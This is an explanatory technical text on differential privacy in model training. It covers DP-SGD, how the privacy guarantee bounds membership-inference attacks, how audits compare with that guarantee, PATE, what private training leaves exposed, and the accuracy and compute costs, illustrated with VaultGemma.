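Differential privacy compares two training sets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of data sets $d$ and $d'$ and every set $S$ of possible results,

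$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S] + \delta$$

The result here is a trained model. Because training is random, the same data could produce many different models, and the formula limits how much one record can change the probability of any group of them. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, including a record can make an outcome at most 2.72 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is 2,981. The same limit applies to removing a record, because either data set can be $d$.

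The number $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. Abadi and colleagues prefer a $\delta$ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

### Clipping and noise

During training, each record has a gradient that shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that record. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and so a large influence. Abadi and colleagues' method, called DP-SGD, limits this influence at every step:

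1. Choose a random batch of records.
2. Calculate each record's gradient separately.
3. Clip the gradients, by shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit $C$ to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
5. Use the result to adjust the parameters.
6. Add the step's privacy loss to a running total.

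Suppose $C$ is 1. A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and is unchanged. No record can now shift the sum by more than 1, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The sum is then divided by the batch size, so larger batches have less noise in the average: its standard deviation is 0.04 for a batch of 100 and 0.004 for a batch of 1,000.

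Each step uses the training data again, so the privacy losses accumulate. Abadi and colleagues introduced a more precise way to add them up. For 10,000 steps with $\sigma = 4$, batches of 1% of the data and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the best earlier theorem gave a total $\varepsilon$ of 9.34, and their method gave 1.26. The lower value is a tighter bound on the privacy loss from the same training.

### The limit on membership inference

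The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker has a rule for declaring that a certain record was in the training data, and let $S$ be all the models for which the rule gives that verdict. If the record was in the data, the probability of landing in $S$ is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

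$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR} + \delta$$

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) uses this inequality to compare guarantees with actual attacks. The table shows what the inequality allows at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when $\delta$ is zero.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most members an attack can find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16% |
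| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit from this inequality |

In the earlier example of a medical training set with 1,000 members, the attacker made 84 correct identifications and 999 wrong ones. If the operator had trained the model with $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker making 999 wrong identifications could expect fewer than three correct ones.

At $\varepsilon = 8$, the inequality allows true-positive rates up to 298%, so it imposes no restriction. Applying the definition to the verdict "not a member" gives a second limit, but at $\varepsilon = 8$ it only rules out true-positive rates above 99.97%.

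### Why verbosity does not weaken the guarantee

The derivation doesn't depend on what the attacker sees. The software calculates its answers from the model, so even an attacker who sees only the answers has a rule that sorts the possible models into those that lead to a "member" verdict and those that don't. The inequality covers every such set of models. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) states the general principle, called a data processing inequality, that further calculation on a private result cannot make it less private.

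An operator of a privately trained model can therefore return scores to 16 digits, complete logprobs or gradients, or even publish the weights, and the same $\varepsilon$ applies no matter how many queries the attacker sends. Confidence masking doesn't provide this guarantee, so label-only attacks could get around MemGuard.

As with counterfactuals, the guarantee covers only what the service calculates from the model alone. It doesn't cover patient records that a hospital's software puts into a prompt, because the model didn't learn them in training.

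### Measured leakage

Real attacks often find much less than the limit allows. An auditor can measure the difference by solving the inequality for $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Erlingsson and colleagues trained a classifier on shopping records with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$. A simple membership attack found 7.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. Those rates imply an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.44, far below 10. The gap can be proportionally wider for language models. In one setting, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) audited a billion-parameter model with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 5$ and estimated $\varepsilon$ at 0.086.

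One reason for the gap is that the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible record and data set, and most records are ordinary. Another is that, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), the analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step, whereas a customer sees only the finished model's answers. The calculation can also overestimate the total privacy loss, and the attack may be weak.

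An operator can't safely treat the gap between DP-SGD's privacy guarantee and the leakage that audits detect as extra protection. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest audits come within about 30% of the guarantee, and some of these use only the final model. The audits plant a record designed to be easy to detect, and one also starts training from deliberately unfavourable parameters.

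But some of those audits overstated their results. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) found that in one audit, the best threshold was selected using the same scores that were then reported. Using valid statistics reduced the audit's estimate by 74% for a model with $\varepsilon = 1$, but by only 12% at $\varepsilon = 10$, so the guarantee at $\varepsilon = 10$ was still close to what an attacker could achieve in that artificial worst case.

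### Adding noise to the answers

An operator can also train the model normally and add the noise to each answer, which is called private prediction. The best-known example is PATE, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2017. The operator divides the training records into separate groups and trains one model, called a teacher, on each group. Each teacher predicts a class for every query. The software counts the predictions for each class, adds random noise to the counts, and returns the class with the highest noisy count.

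Suppose 250 teachers classify a photograph, and 200 vote for cat, 35 for dog and 15 for fox. Each training record belongs to one teacher, so changing a record can move at most one vote, for example making the counts 199, 36 and 15. If the software adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 20 to each count, each answer has an $\varepsilon$ of 2/20, or 0.1. The noise would change the winner less than once in 1,000 answers, but it would often do so in a close vote, such as 95 to 90.

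Here, too, the operator could publish all three noisy counts instead of just the label without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the proof covers the counts and the software calculates the label from them.

More queries weaken the privacy guarantee. Each new answer draws on the private teachers again with fresh noise, and the factors multiply, so two answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can make a combined outcome $e^{0.1}\times e^{0.1} = e^{0.2}$ times as likely. By simple addition, ten answers bring the total $\varepsilon$ to 1 and 80 bring it to 8. More precise accounting slows this growth but doesn't stop it, so the service has to stop answering at some point. It must also count all customers' queries together, because customers can compare answers.

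PATE keeps privacy loss from growing indefinitely by using the teachers to label a limited number of public examples and training a new model, the student, on those labels. The operator releases only the student. Its answers are computed from labels that are already differentially private, so they add nothing to the total privacy loss.

Private prediction without a student model remains a research topic for language models. *SnapAudit* (2025) tests methods that protect private examples placed in a prompt. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that keeping a privacy guarantee over many queries is still difficult.

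### What stays exposed

Differential privacy protects individual training records but doesn't hide the model's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues illustrated this in 2016 with a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private, yet an attacker can still recover the zeros by equation solving. The same applies to a useful model. If private training changed the two-feature classifier's weights from 2 and −2 to 1.9 and −2.2, an attacker could solve for the new weights and the offset from three exact scores and have a copy as good as the original. Private training also doesn't prevent attacks that recover a language model's width or system prompt, or that train an imitation on its answers.

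Differential privacy gives weaker protection to information that appears in several records. Comparing a training set that contains $k$ copies of a record with one that contains none requires applying the definition $k$ times, so $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 2$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the highest true-positive rate an attack can achieve rises from 0.74% for one copy to 5.5% for two and 40% for three. With four copies, this inequality gives no limit.

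The definition of a record therefore matters as much as $\varepsilon$. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2, with each sequence of 1,024 tokens counted as one record. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), a document could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. A novel of 100,000 tokens would fill about 98 records even if it appeared only once.

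Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence but can generally provide a fact found in many sequences. This slightly overstates the protection, since $\varepsilon = 2$ still lets one sequence make an answer up to 7.4 times as likely. They recommend protecting all of a user's data together where developers can tell which data belong to each user.

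Differential privacy is poorly suited to some tasks. A face recogniser has to learn what each person looks like, so a strict limit on what it learns from all of a person's photographs would stop it from recognising that person.

### Accuracy and computing cost

Noise and clipping also remove information the model could have used. Modi and colleagues cite results from around 2022 in which the best private model reached only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon \approx 1$. Getting above 80% required an $\varepsilon$ of about 8, while non-private models exceed 99%. Developers who want a useful model therefore have an incentive to choose values of $\varepsilon$ that guarantee little privacy.

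In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how best to use a fixed amount of computing for private training. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters under different amounts of noise. For the same amount of computing, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one, because larger batches were a better use of the computing. Well-chosen configurations needed between 5 and 100 times less computing than their baselines. Sometimes extra computing barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger $\varepsilon$.

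Google used this work to plan VaultGemma. Training ran on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, or about 53 trillion tokens in total. That is about four passes through a 13-trillion-token data set. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The first three rows are test scores from Google's report. The last two come from Ramesh and colleagues, who had each model write encyclopedia articles and used another model to measure the percentage of claims that the real articles supported.

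| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google says VaultGemma is comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier, though it did clearly worse than GPT-2 on HellaSwag. The science result is striking because the articles were written after GPT-2's release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also has a newer design. But Gemma 2 2B, which has the same data mixture as VaultGemma and twice as many parameters, scored about as well as Gemma 3 on both sets of articles.

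Google prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no memorised text, even counting near-copies. This is consistent with the model's mathematical privacy guarantee. Every ordinary Gemma model Google tested had memorised some training text.

Private fine-tuning reduces accuracy less, but it can still keep the model from learning the new material. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on new articles. On the articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were supported after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. Without fine-tuning the figure was 32.9%, so at $\varepsilon = 8$ the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. The noise also spread probability over more tokens, including wrong ones. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so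 the model can still repeat whatever it memorised earlier.

The amount of extra computing that private training needs depends heavily on the software. For a model with a billion parameters, storing a separate gradient for each of 1,000 records would take a trillion numbers. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) describes methods that avoid most of this storage. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports tests on models of up to about 100 million parameters, in which private training with Google's library ran at speeds ranging from nearly normal to less than half of normal. In those tests, another library, Opacus, was sometimes more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

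Researchers with modest equipment still run into memory limits. In October 2026, *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* reported privately fine-tuning only the last two layers and output layer of a 355-million-parameter model, because the whole model would not fit on the available processors. Sinha (2026), in the June talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still used VaultGemma as the proof that private training works at production scale.
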